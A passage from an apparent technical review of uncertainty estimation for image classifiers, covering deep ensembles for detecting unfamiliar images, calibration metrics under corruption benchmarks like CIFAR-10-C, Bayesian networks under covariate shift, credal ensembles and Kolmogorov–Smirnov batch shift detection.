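| MNIST → Fashion-MNIST | Manchingal | ResNet-50 | 0.838 | 0.923 | – |
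| MNIST → K-MNIST | Manchingal | ResNet-50 | 0.945 | 0.958 | – |
| Known → new bacteria | Ren and colleagues | Small convolutional | 0.634 | 0.682 | 0.695 (20 members) |

Ensembles of five networks beat a single network in every row, with gains ranging from less than 0.01 to more than 0.09. Using more than five members adds less than 0.02. The choice of network can matter more than ensemble size. On Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, van Amersfoort and colleagues' single network scored slightly higher than Ren and colleagues' ensemble of five LeNets.

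An AUROC of 0.84 or 0.86 still leaves a lot of overlap between the two datasets' scores. When Ren and colleagues set a threshold that put 80% of one dataset on the correct side, 27.5% of the other dataset fell on the wrong side with five LeNets, and 24.0% with 20.

Average scores can make the separation look much better than it is. In Manchingal's MNIST experiment, the ensemble's mean entropy was 0.031 on digits and 0.584 on clothes, nearly 19 times as high. But the standard deviation on clothes was 0.587, larger than the mean, so many clothing images must have scored low. Unlike standard ensembles, Manchingal's average the members' outputs before converting them into probabilities.

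Other methods can beat an ensemble on these pairs with a single network. van Amersfoort and colleagues' method, DUQ, learns a central point for each class and measures uncertainty as an image's distance from the nearest one. It scored 0.955 on Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, compared with 0.861 for their ensemble. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, DUQ scored 0.927 and the ensemble of five scored 0.933. They suspect that CIFAR-10 is complicated enough for the ensemble's members to fit it in different ways, which makes their disagreement more informative. Their result on a toy dataset of two interlocking crescents supports this idea. The dataset was so simple that all the members separated the crescents with nearly the same diagonal line, and the ensemble was uncertain only along that line.

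Results are worse when the unfamiliar classes resemble the familiar ones. The new bacteria are related to the known ones, and even an ensemble of 20 networks reached only 0.695. Manchingal also tested an ImageNet ensemble on ImageNet-O, a set of unfamiliar images chosen because they had fooled an earlier network, and got an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than guessing.

### Ambiguous digits and unfamiliar images

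Clean test sets make total uncertainty look like a better detector of unfamiliar classes than it is. Almost every MNIST digit is easy to read and gets an entropy near zero, so even moderate entropy on a picture of a coat stands out. If many of the digits were ambiguous, they would have moderate entropy too, and the coat would no longer stand out.

*Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes how Dirty-MNIST deliberately creates this situation. The ambiguous digits come from a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses each image into a short code and can turn codes back into images. Decoding a point between the codes of two digits gives a shape between them, such as one that could be a 4 or a 9. Networks train on both clean and ambiguous digits, so both count as familiar, and the unfamiliar images come from Fashion-MNIST.

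In the earlier five-member example, total uncertainty was 0.693 nats when every member split its probability evenly between two classes, and 0.673 when three members were certain of one class and two were certain of another. Suppose the first case is a digit midway between a 4 and a 9, and the second is a handbag that three members classify as a 0 and two as an 8. Any total uncertainty threshold that flags the handbag also flags the digit. Mutual information separates the two images, but only because the members disagree about the handbag. If all five split their probability evenly between 0 and 8 for the handbag, none of the scores could distinguish the two images.

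*Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) measured the effect for single networks, where entropy can't be split into parts by comparing members. Three models reached an AUROC of only about 0.84 for Dirty-MNIST against Fashion-MNIST. AUROC averages over the normal images, so a reasonable average can hide a weak result on one group of them. If half of the normal images are clean digits and half are ambiguous, and every clothing image outscores every clean digit, an AUROC of 0.84 means that clothing outscores the ambiguous digits in only 68% of pairs.

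To fix this, they used the network's internal features instead of its probabilities. They fitted a probability distribution to the features of the training images and treated an image as unfamiliar if its features had low density under that distribution. This separates ambiguous digits, which resemble many training images, from handbags, which resemble none, and the AUROC rose to 0.999. The method depends on a network designed to give different images different features. An ordinary fully connected network can give a handbag the same features as a digit, and the density then can't distinguish them.

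Dirty-MNIST is also relevant to the finding by Schweighofer and colleagues that total uncertainty usually detects unfamiliar datasets better than epistemic uncertainty does. They suggest that total uncertainty has this advantage because the familiar datasets contain little ambiguity. If so, the advantage may disappear in a deployed system that receives many ordinary but ambiguous images.

### Why ReLU classifiers can stay certain far from the data

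It seems natural to expect an ensemble's uncertainty to keep growing as inputs move away from the training data. Ulmer and Cinà (2021), in *Know Your Limits*, prove that, under mild conditions, it eventually stops changing. Their proof covers classifiers that use ReLU, a very common operation between layers that keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. It runs as follows:

1. Each ReLU unit is either on, passing its value along, or off. While no unit switches, the whole network reduces to a linear formula, Vx + a, which gives one raw score (a logit) per class.
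2. Each pattern of on and off units applies within a region of the input space. The regions are convex, meaning that a straight line between two points in a region never leaves it, and their number is finite.
3. Take any input and increase one of its features without limit. The input moves in a straight line, so it can't leave a region and return. With a finite number of regions, it must eventually enter one that it never leaves.
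4. In that final region, each logit changes at a constant rate. If the matrix V contains no zeros, every logit heads towards plus or minus infinity.
5. The softmax function, which turns logits into probabilities, depends only on the gaps between them. As the gaps widen, the probabilities settle at fixed values. If the rates differ between classes, the class with the highest rate approaches a probability of 1.

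For example, suppose two classes have logits of 2t and t, where t is the growing feature. The first class has a probability of 73% at t = 1, 99.3% at t = 5 and 99.995% at t = 10, so the network's confidence increases as the input becomes more unusual.

For an ensemble, the theorem requires every member to satisfy the condition on V in its own final region. Maximum probability, total uncertainty, mutual information and the variance of the members' probabilities then converge to fixed values.

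The fixed value can still be high. If the rates differ between classes in every member, each member ends up certain of one class. The ensemble's uncertainty then depends only on how the members' votes split, and moving the input further doesn't change it. An ensemble can therefore detect some distant inputs, but only if its members happen to favour different classes in that direction.

Ulmer and Cinà illustrated this on a two-crescent dataset like the one van Amersfoort and colleagues used, where an ordinary ensemble had large open regions of constant uncertainty. These regions were less apparent when training encouraged the ensemble members to differ. The main exceptions to the theorem lie along decision boundaries parallel to an axis, where V contains zeros because moving along the boundary doesn't change the prediction. In one of their examples, about 6.3% of the plotted points had a zero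 in V.

The proof is less relevant to images than to measurements with no upper limit, such as some medical readings. Pixel brightness has a maximum, so a NotMNIST letter may never reach the final region, and the theorem doesn't predict how uncertain an ensemble will be about it. Still, the theorem is a reason to doubt that uncertainty generally grows with distance. The bacteria experiment is another, although the theorem doesn't cover discrete inputs like DNA letters. Ren and colleagues measured each new class's genetic distance from the nearest known class. The correlation between this distance and AUROC was 0.277 for an ensemble of 20, compared with 0.570 for their own method, so the ensemble detected distant bacteria only slightly better than close ones.

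van Amersfoort and colleagues add that a classifier may be right to ignore a large change. Suppose the label depends only on the sign of one feature, and a second feature that was always close to zero in training suddenly takes the value 1,000. Training for accuracy gives the network no reason to respond to the second feature. If it is a medical reading, a doctor would want an alarm. If it is the temperature on a distant planet, the prediction is still sound.

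### Flaws in the dataset pairs

A pair of datasets is misleading if the foreign images contain familiar classes. The letter I is a mild case, since many people would also read it as a 1. Intel Image includes streets and seas, so some of its photographs may show cars or ships, which are CIFAR-10 classes. CIFAR-100 has a separate class for pickup trucks, but a CIFAR-10 network that confidently labels one a truck is wrong only under the datasets' class definitions. Using SVHN as the foreign set for MNIST would be worse, because both contain the digits 0 to 9 and the pair would therefore test a change of style rather than new classes.

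Ambiguity in the familiar dataset causes the opposite problem. Van Amersfoort and colleagues note that some CIFAR-10 cats and dogs are impossible to tell apart at 32 × 32 pixels. A good ensemble should be uncertain about them, but this lowers its AUROC whenever such an image gets a higher uncertainty score than an image of a house number.

Pairs can also differ in ways unrelated to the objects shown. Ren and colleagues trained a generative model, which estimates how probable an image is, on Fashion-MNIST. The model assigned higher probabilities to MNIST digits than to clothes, and its AUROC for detecting unfamiliar images was only 0.089. This was largely due to the black background. The share of black pixels in an image had a correlation of 0.85 with the model's estimate, and digit images contain many black pixels.

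Reversing that score, so that images rated as more probable count as more suspicious, would give an AUROC of 0.911. This is higher than any ensemble result for the pair in the table above, even though the score mostly tracks the amount of black in an image. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the same reversal turns 0.095 into 0.905, about the same as van Amersfoort and colleagues' single classifier. The reversal is not reliable in practice, because it requires knowing in advance which way the foreign images differ. But it shows that a high AUROC on these pairs does not establish that a score responds to unfamiliar objects. Holding out classes from the same dataset removes much of the difference between familiar and foreign images that makes the reversal work.

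A method can also gain prior knowledge of the foreign images through tuning. Van Amersfoort and colleagues point out that with access to these images, one could simply train a classifier to tell the two datasets apart. For Fashion-MNIST against MNIST, their group and Ren's both tuned their methods on NotMNIST instead. This is fairer, but it still assumes that the foreign images used for tuning resemble those used for testing.

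Ren and colleagues' method, which corrects the generative model for background, reached 0.994 on that pair, and later papers often list this figure alongside ensemble results. *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) reports a failed attempt to reproduce it with the published code. The best version of the method proposed in that paper scored 0.826 with its default settings.

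For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues chose the setting whose uncertainty best separated correct from incorrect predictions on held-out CIFAR-10 images, without using images from other datasets. That setting also worked well on SVHN. They prefer this approach because there is no ready-made dataset of the inputs that matter most, such as MRI scans showing a new disease, to tune on.

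## Testing calibration as images are increasingly corrupted

Corrupted images keep their correct labels, since a blurred photograph of a frog still shows a frog. Experimenters can therefore measure whether a classifier's confidence falls as fast as its accuracy when corruption increases.

### Building the corrupted test sets

The simplest test sets apply one change in increasing amounts, as Ovadia and colleagues did when they rotated and translated MNIST digits. When they shifted a digit sideways, pixels that left one edge reappeared at the opposite edge. Every step uses the same digits, so any difference in the scores comes from the change. Rotation has a natural limit, because a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

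MNIST-C has more variety, but each corruption comes at only one strength. Mu and Gilmer (2019) started with 31 ways of altering a digit and kept 15, including noise, blur, fog, an inverted stripe and a filter that leaves only outlines. They wanted corruptions that lower accuracy, leave the digit readable, could plausibly occur in practice and cause different kinds of failure. A small convolutional network that scored 99.2% on clean digits averaged about 91% on the corrupted ones. Its accuracy was 56.3% on translated digits and 67.2% on outlines. These two corruptions caused more than half of the errors, so an average over MNIST-C depends heavily on them.

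A corruption is a shift only if the network hasn't trained on it. When Mu and Gilmer gave the same network extra training on a single corruption, its accuracy on that corruption rose to about 99%. Extra training on 30 of the 31 corruptions raised average accuracy on the remaining one from 90.4% to only 91.7%. A study therefore needs to report which alterations its training images included.

CIFAR-10-C contains images altered by several types of corruption, each at five strengths. It follows the design of ImageNet-C, which *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Surface Variations* (2018) introduced to test networks on changes that rarely confuse people, such as snow, blur and pixelation. The strengths are set separately for each corruption, so fog at strength 3 may do more or less damage than noise at strength 3. The standard set has 15 types of corruption, but Ovadia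 and colleagues used 16 and other researchers have used 18, so averages from different papers are not strictly comparable.

### Three measures and their weaknesses

Expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The experimenter sorts predictions into bands by confidence, finds the gap in each band, and weights it by the band's share of the images:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

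Here n_b is the number of images in band b and N is the total. Suppose a network classifies 100 blurred photographs:

| Confidence band | Images | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 20 | 0.60 | 14 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 30 | 0.80 | 21 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 50 | 0.96 | 40 | 0.80 | 0.16 |

The ECE is 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.13. On average, confidence differs from accuracy by 13 percentage points.

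That figure depends on the choice of bands. With all 100 images in one band, average confidence is 0.84 and accuracy is 0.75, so the ECE drops to 0.09. The drop occurs because the network was underconfident in the lowest band, which offsets some of the overconfidence elsewhere when the bands are merged. *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) points out that banding also makes the measure sensitive to small test sets.

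A low ECE doesn't guarantee useful predictions. A network that gives each CIFAR-10 class a probability of 10% on every image is perfectly calibrated, because it is right 10% of the time, but its predictions contain no information about which class an image belongs to.

The Brier score penalizes that case. It is the sum of the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the true values, which are 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. A prediction of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.09 + 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.14 if the first class is correct and 1.34 if the third is. Scores range from 0, which is perfect, to 2. The worthless network above scores 0.90 on every image.

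The Brier score rewards accuracy as well as calibration, so a network can score better than another even if its confidence is less trustworthy. The score is also insensitive to very small probabilities. If a network lowers the probability of the correct class a hundredfold, from 1% to 0.01%, that class's contribution to the score rises only from 0.980 to 0.9998.

Negative log-likelihood is the cross-entropy loss measured on test images, so it rises sharply with such mistakes. In the same example it doubles, from 4.6 to 9.2. But a few images can dominate the average. If a network gives the correct class a probability of 90% on 99 images and one in a million on the hundredth, the average is 0.242, compared with 0.105 without the last image.

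The Brier score and negative log-likelihood are proper scoring rules. ECE is not, but it is the only one of the three that measures calibration alone. Most careful studies report at least two of these metrics.

### Seven methods on corrupted CIFAR-10

In the best-known comparison, Ovadia and colleagues trained 20-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 and tested them on 80 corrupted versions of the test set, made by applying 16 corruptions at five strengths each. They compared a single network, the same network with temperature scaling, an ensemble of ten, Monte Carlo dropout and stochastic variational inference. They also tested two variants that need less computation because they apply dropout or variational inference only to the network's last layer. They tuned every method on 10,000 clean images held out of training, so the tuning used no information about the corruptions.

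The table gives the median and upper quartile over the corrupted versions. A quarter of the versions did worse than the upper quartile.

| Method | Brier, median | Brier, upper quartile | ECE, median | ECE, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.425 | 0.747 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.392 | 0.670 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.299 | 0.572 | 0.037 | 0.110 |
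| Dropout | 0.349 | 0.633 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Variational inference | 0.363 | 0.604 | 0.064 | 0.187 |
| Last-layer dropout | 0.416 | 0.728 | 0.136 | 0.292 |
| Last-layer variational inference | 0.431 | 0.732 | 0.135 | 0.275 |

(The paper's formula for the Brier score divides by the number of classes, which would cap it at 0.2 for CIFAR-10. The published values are well above that, so they must be plain sums, as in the examples above.)

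The ensemble had the best Brier scores, but dropout had a slightly lower median ECE (0.034 against 0.037). The two methods were therefore about equally well calibrated at the median, and the ensemble scored better because its predictions were more often right or distinguished easy images from hard ones better. Under the more damaging corruptions, the ensemble was better calibrated, with an upper-quartile ECE of 0.110 against 0.174 for dropout. The last-layer methods did almost no better than a single network.

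An ensemble of ten networks has ten times as many weights as one network, which might explain its advantage. To check, the researchers doubled the number of filters in the single network and in the dropout network. Neither became more accurate or better calibrated under medium or strong corruption. Performance kept improving as the ensemble grew to 50 members, but the first five gave most of the gain.

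Part of the explanation is that the ensemble's confidence, which is the largest value in its averaged prediction, can never exceed the average of its members' confidences. The two are equal only when all the members share a top choice. If one member gives 90% to class A and 10% to class B, and another does the reverse, the average is 50% for each class. Averaging therefore lowers confidence on images where the members disagree about the top class, and corruption makes such images more common. But averaging can't correct overconfidence that all the members share.

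A more recent test shows how much overconfidence remains. *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* followed the same protocol with 18-layer networks and reported results at the highest corruption strength separately:

| Method | Accuracy, clean | ECE, clean | Accuracy, strength 5 | ECE, strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 94.1% | 0.034 | 55.8% | 0.323 |
| Dropout | 93.6% | 0.021 | 57.8% | 0.251 |
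| Deep ensemble | 95.2% | 0.007 | 57.5% | 0.206 |

Under strong corruption, the ensemble was barely more accurate than the single network, so most of its benefit came from lower confidence. Its confidence was still far too high. If it was overconfident in every band, its ECE of 0.206 puts its average confidence at about 78%, when its accuracy was 57.5%. Its calibration error on clean images was about 30 times smaller, so testing on clean images alone would not have revealed the problem.

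### Why correcting confidence on clean images is not enough

Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by one constant, T, before the softmax. An engineer picks the T that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood on held-out images. A value above 1 makes every prediction less confident and leaves the order of the classes unchanged, so accuracy stays the same.

On clean images, this simple correction works very well. *Target-Agnostic Calibration under Distribution Shift with Frequency-Aware Gradient Rectification* (2025) reports that it cut the ECE of a 50-layer network on CIFAR-10 from 4.16% to 1.14%. It is limited under shift because T reflects only the overconfidence present in clean images. Suppose a network choosing between two classes typically has logits 4 apart, which gives a confidence of 98%, but is right 88% of the time. Setting T to 2 halves the gap and lowers confidence to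 88%. If blur then shrinks the typical gap to 3 and accuracy to 60%, the corrected confidence is still 82%. T would need to be much larger, but there is no way to tell that from the clean images.

Ovadia and colleagues found that temperature scaling did best where the shift was mild. On corrupted CIFAR-10, its lower-quartile ECE was 0.022, better than the ensemble's 0.031, but its upper-quartile ECE was 0.180, worse than the ensemble's 0.110. On shifted MNIST digits, nearly every method except the plain single network had a better Brier score than temperature scaling.

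In the study's summary tables for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the temperature-scaled network had a lower ECE and a lower Brier score than the unscaled one at every quartile. These results don't support what two of the study's authors, Jasper Snoek and Zachary Nado (2020), wrote in a blog post, that temperature scaling "often made things worse on shifted data". The harm is clear only in their test on online advertising data, where scaling raised the median ECE from 0.097 to 0.113. For images, a fairer conclusion is that temperature scaling helps less as the shift grows and can stop helping altogether. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of satellite-image classifiers, the ECE under simulated cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles reduced the calibration error there, but much of it remained.

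Temperature scaling can be combined with ensembling. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models on eight tasks with natural rather than synthetic shifts, such as a change of hospital scanner. Ensembling improved calibration on both familiar and shifted images, whichever calibration correction they used. On shifted images, correcting each member before averaging worked better than correcting the averaged prediction.

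This may be because averaging members that are already calibrated on familiar images makes the ensemble's confidence lower than its accuracy on those images. This underconfidence becomes useful once shift lowers the accuracy, but correcting the average afterwards removes it. Roschewitz and colleagues found that better calibration under shift often came with worse calibration on familiar images, which fits this explanation. The same effect may also explain why some earlier studies they cite found ensembles no better calibrated than their members.

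### MNIST ranks the methods differently

On MNIST, by contrast, Ovadia and colleagues found that stochastic variational inference had the best Brier score by a wide margin under large rotations and translations, although it had the lowest accuracy on clean digits. It was the least confident method overall, and its confident predictions were correct more often than those of the other methods.

On CIFAR-10, the same method came third by median Brier score, behind the ensemble and dropout. The researchers could not get it to work well on ImageNet, and on the advertising data it performed so poorly that they left it out of the plots. Ensembles did best on most measures for CIFAR-10, ImageNet and a text dataset. The researchers conclude that the ranking on MNIST does not reflect the rankings on the other datasets, which mostly agree with each other.

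This is probably the study's most important result for choosing a benchmark. A team that compared methods only on rotated digits would have chosen variational inference, then found it hard to train on larger images and less reliable under corruption. Ensemble results on MNIST may likewise not carry over to larger images.

The images themselves may not have caused the reversal, because the networks, the shifts and the way variational inference was applied also differed between the datasets. The MNIST network was a small LeNet, and the CIFAR-10 network was a 20-layer ResNet. The MNIST shifts were rotations and translations, while the CIFAR-10 shifts were mostly noise, blur, weather effects and digital distortions. Variational inference covered every layer on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 the researchers applied it to one layer in each block, removed batch normalisation and changed the activation function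 to make training succeed. A cleaner test would run one network design on both datasets with the same corruptions.

### Pixels that never change in training

Variational inference is a rough way to approximate a Bayesian neural network. Such a network starts from a prior, a probability distribution over possible weights, and updates it with the training data to get the posterior. It predicts by averaging over many sets of weights drawn from the posterior. If a rough approximation does well on shifted digits, a more exact one might do better.

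Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, found the opposite. They used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples the posterior much more accurately. On clean images the Bayesian networks were competitive with ensembles or better, but many corruptions severely hurt their performance. In an earlier experiment that the paper cites, a Bayesian network beat a conventionally trained one by more than five percentage points on clean CIFAR-10. On the most heavily pixelated images it scored 44%, while the conventional network scored 69%.

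Their explanation begins with the black border around MNIST digits:

1. Some pixels near the edge have the value zero in every training image.
2. In a fully connected network, a first-layer weight attached to such a pixel always multiplies zero, so it has no effect on any training prediction.
3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior is proportional to p(D | W) p(W), where D is the training data and W the weights. The first factor doesn't depend on this weight. If the prior treats the weight as independent of the others, its posterior is therefore the same as its prior.
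4. Each sampled network thus has a random value for this weight. When noise lights up the pixel in a test image, the network multiplies the noise by that random value and passes the result to the next layer.

The effect adds up over many pixels. The prior for MNIST gave each weight a standard deviation of 0.1. If a corruption raises 100 border pixels from 0 to 0.5, the input to each first-layer unit changes by a random amount with a standard deviation of √100 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.5.

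Conventional training usually includes a penalty on large weights. The weight on a border pixel doesn't help reduce the training loss, so the penalty pushes it towards zero and the trained network ignores that pixel. A deep ensemble averages several such networks, so it ignores the pixel too.

The argument extends to any weighted sum of pixels that stays constant in training. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same value, their difference is always zero, and the data can't determine how the network should respond to it. Convolutional networks apply the same weights all over the image, so for them the relevant patterns are those within small patches. Noise should therefore do more harm than moving a digit, because it creates patches unlike any in training, while moving a digit leaves its patches unchanged. In the experiments, the Bayesian networks did worst on noise, fog and brightness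 and best on shearing, scaling, rotation and translation.

Variational inference usually treats weights as independent of one another, so it can't represent most of these patterns and suffers less from them. Single black pixels are the exception, because each involves only one weight per unit. Izmailov and colleagues compared the methods on MNIST-C with a fully connected network and reported these accuracies:

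| Test images | Conventional network | Variational inference | Hamiltonian Monte Carlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Scale | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Outline filter | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

These results help reconcile the two studies. Ovadia and colleagues used the rough approximation, which avoids much of the problem, and tested it on rotations and translations, which rarely cause the problem in a convolutional network. The table also shows that the ranking can change within MNIST, where variational inference beats the conventional network on brightness, stripes and outlines but loses on noise, blur and scale. The choice of corruptions can therefore change the ranking as easily as the choice of dataset.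 Results also depend on the network. On brightness, the conventional network here scored 50.6%, while Mu and Gilmer's convolutional one scored 97.3%.

These experiments mainly measured accuracy, but calibration on CIFAR-10-C followed a similar pattern. The Bayesian networks had a better ECE on average than a single conventional network, but a much worse ECE than an ensemble of ten when corruption was strong. A prior that keeps weights small where the training images vary little removed much of the disadvantage on CIFAR-10.

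If the weight penalty has driven the border weights to zero in every ensemble member, a change confined to the border can't alter any member's prediction, so it can't alter their disagreement. The digit is still readable and the predictions are still correct, which is ideal for calibration, but the ensemble fails to detect the shift. Izmailov and colleagues note that without a penalty, these weights stay at their random starting values. The members would then respond differently to the border, which should raise their disagreement and lower their accuracy. A training setting that papers rarely discuss could therefore determine whether an ensemble reacts to this kind of shift.

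### Ensembles that report ranges of probabilities

Several recent methods report an ensemble's predictions as a credal set, a set of plausible probability distributions, instead of a single average. Wang, Cuzzolin and colleagues (2024), in *Credal Wrapper of Model Averaging for Uncertainty Estimation on Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, build one from an ordinary ensemble without retraining it. For each class, they take the lowest and highest probability that any member gives. To turn these ranges into a single prediction, they move the same fraction of the way up each one, choosing the fraction that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

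They report a lower ECE on CIFAR-10-C than ordinary averaging gives. A small example suggests why. Suppose four members assign 100% to class one and the fifth assigns 100% to class two. Ordinary averaging gives class one 80%, but the credal method gives each class 50% because both have a range of 0 to 1. One disagreeing member therefore removes most of the confidence, which is useful when corruption has made the whole ensemble overconfident. However, the method also gives the same prediction for a four-to-one split as for a three-to-two split, regardless of which class the majority chose. This could make the ensemble too cautious on clean images, where the majority is usually right.

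Another approach changes the training so that disagreement between members has a more meaningful source than their random starting weights. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Wang, Faza and colleagues, 2026) trains each member on a different share of the hardest images in every batch, from half of the batch up to all of it. Hard images may represent rare groups that become more common under shift, so each member is in effect trained for a different amount of shift. On clean CIFAR-10, averaging the members' predictions gave an ECE of 0.0038, compared with 0.0051 for a standard ensemble. On CIFAR-10-C, across the five corruption strengths, the width of the credal set separated corrupted from clean images better than two other methods with similar training did.

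The CIFAR-10-C result concerns detection, not calibration, and the two are hard to connect for credal methods. ECE compares a single confidence value with accuracy, and the paper notes that no principled version exists yet for sets of probabilities. It also warns against expecting detection to improve steadily with corruption strength, because the levels reflect how severe the damage looks to people. Detection did not improve steadily in the paper's tests on CIFAR-100.

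A more basic check is whether the sets widen as accuracy falls. *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making* tested this on corrupted microscope images of blood cells, measuring each set's width as the average gap between the upper and lower probabilities. As the corruption strengthened, accuracy fell substantially, but the sets from existing credal methods, including both of those above, widened only slightly. The sets from the paper's own method widened much more. That method uses one network and bases the width on how many training images have internal features similar to those of the new image, so the width doesn't depend on disagreement between networks.

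## Detecting shift when only part of a batch is perturbed

CIFAR-10-C corrupts every test image, but in practice a fault may affect only some images. If ten cameras feed one classifier and one has a dirty lens, about a tenth of the incoming images are blurred. Average uncertainty then rises only slightly, and each blurred image's uncertainty score may fall within the normal range. A batch test pools the evidence by running a two-sample test on the scores of many images.

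### The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (KS) test compares two samples of a single number, such as the entropy of each prediction. For any value z, let F_p(z) be the share of normal images that score z or less, and let F_q(z) be the same share for the new images. The test statistic is the largest gap between the two:

Z = max |F_p(z) − F_q(z)|, over all values of z

Suppose five normal images score 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.60, and five new images score 0.15, 0.40, 0.50, 0.70 and 0.80. Four of the normal images score 0.30 or less, but only one of the new images does. The gap between these fractions is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and no other cutoff gives a larger gap.

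Even without a shift, two samples of five images would differ by 0.6 or more 36% of the time. This probability is the p-value, and the usual rule is to declare a shift only if it is below 5%. With 20 images in each sample, the same difference has a p-value of about 0.1%.

A classifier with ten classes gives ten probabilities per image. Rabanser and colleagues run a separate KS test on each one, a method called black box shift detection (BBSD). Ten independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time. They therefore use the Bonferroni correction, dividing the level by the number of tests, and declare a shift only if the smallest p-value is below 0.05/10 = 0.005. This stricter threshold misses more real shifts, but it keeps the overall false-alarm rate at or below 5% even when the tests depend on one another, as they do here because the ten probabilities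 add up to 1.

The normal images must come from outside the training set. Networks are usually more confident on images they were trained on, so a comparison with training images could indicate a shift when there is none.

### Results for a tenth, half and all of the batch

Rabanser and colleagues tested this method on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ten kinds of shift. They applied each shift to 10%, 50% or 100% of the test images, drew batches of 10 to 10,000, and repeated each test on five random splits of the held-out images. The detector was a single ResNet-18 classifier, so the results show how well a batch test works on the outputs of one network rather than an ensemble. The table gives the share of runs in which the test detected the shift.

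| Images in batch | 10% altered | 50% altered | 100% altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.61 |
| 200 | 0.28 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 1,000 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.86 |

With 50 images, the test detected most shifts that affected the whole batch but only a quarter of those that affected a tenth of it. Even with 1,000 images, it missed almost half of the shifts that affected a tenth of the batch.

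These averages make partial shifts look easier to detect than they are, because the percentage isn't always the share of images altered. In one of the ten kinds of shift, half the images were always rotated, moved or enlarged, and only the number of deleted zeros varied. In another, the batch contained only zeros, whatever share of them the researchers altered. The test detected both kinds every time with 1,000 images. Leaving them out lowers the three detection rates at that size to about 0.43, 0.65 and 0.80.

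The kind of shift mattered at least as much as the fraction:

| Shift | 50 images | 1,000 images | 10,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak Gaussian noise | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Medium Gaussian noise | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| Strong Gaussian noise | 0.53 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Small rotation, movement and zoom | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Medium rotation, movement and zoom | 0.60 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Large rotation, movement and zoom | 0.70 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
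| Adversarial changes | 0.40 | 0.83 | 0.90 |
| Zeros deleted | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| Medium rotation etc., zeros deleted | 0.87 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Only zeros, medium rotation etc. | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each figure covers 30 runs (two datasets, three fractions and five splits), so a difference of 0.03 is a single run.

The paper's text lists medium Gaussian noise among both the easy and the hard shifts. The noise was hard to detect by the paper's own figures, which give a detection rate of only 0.23 at 1,000 images. The "easy" entry may be a mistake for the medium rotation, movement and zoom shift, which reached 0.90 and appears in neither list.

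A test that uses only an uncertainty score could miss the shift in the zeros-only batches. Entropy does not depend on which class a prediction favours, and clean zeros are easy digits, so an ensemble would probably give them low, normal-looking entropy. The classifier's outputs were enough to detect the shift from just 20 images, because nearly all the probability went to one class.

Discarding the confidence also makes detection worse. Averaged over all the shifts, the test on the full probabilities detected 70% at 1,000 images, while a test on the predicted labels alone detected 46%. KS tests on the raw pixels detected 54%. A network trained to tell the new batch from normal images detected 51%, and it did especially badly on batches of 100 or fewer because it had little data to learn from.

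### Why small fractions are hard to detect

If a fraction d of the batch is altered, the batch's scores are a mixture of normal and altered ones:

F_batch(z) = (1 − d) F_p(z) + d F_q(z)

Subtracting F_p(z) from both sides leaves d [F_q(z) − F_p(z)] on the right. The gap at every point, including the largest gap, is therefore d times what it would be if the whole batch were perturbed.

To be detected, the gap must exceed the variation that chance produces, which shrinks only with the square root of the sample size. For n new images and m normal ones, the threshold at the 5% level is about 1.36 × √(1/n + 1/m). Halving the fraction of perturbed images halves the gap, so detecting it takes four times as many images in each sample. In general, the number needed grows with the inverse square of the gap.

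Suppose the largest gap is 0.6 when every image is altered, and the two samples are equal in size. The expected gap then reaches the threshold at these sizes:

| Fraction altered | Expected gap | Images per sample, one test | Images per sample, ten tests with Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.06 | 1,030 | 1,660 |
| 50% | 0.30 | 41 | 67 |
| 100% | 0.60 | 10 | 17 |

At these sample sizes, the test detects the shift only about half the time or slightly more, because the observed gap varies around its expected value. Detecting the shift reliably requires larger samples.

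The approximation is rough for small samples. With ten images in each sample, the gap can only be a multiple of 0.1. A gap of 0.6 has an exact p-value of 5.2%, so the smallest gap that is significant at the 5% level is 0.7.

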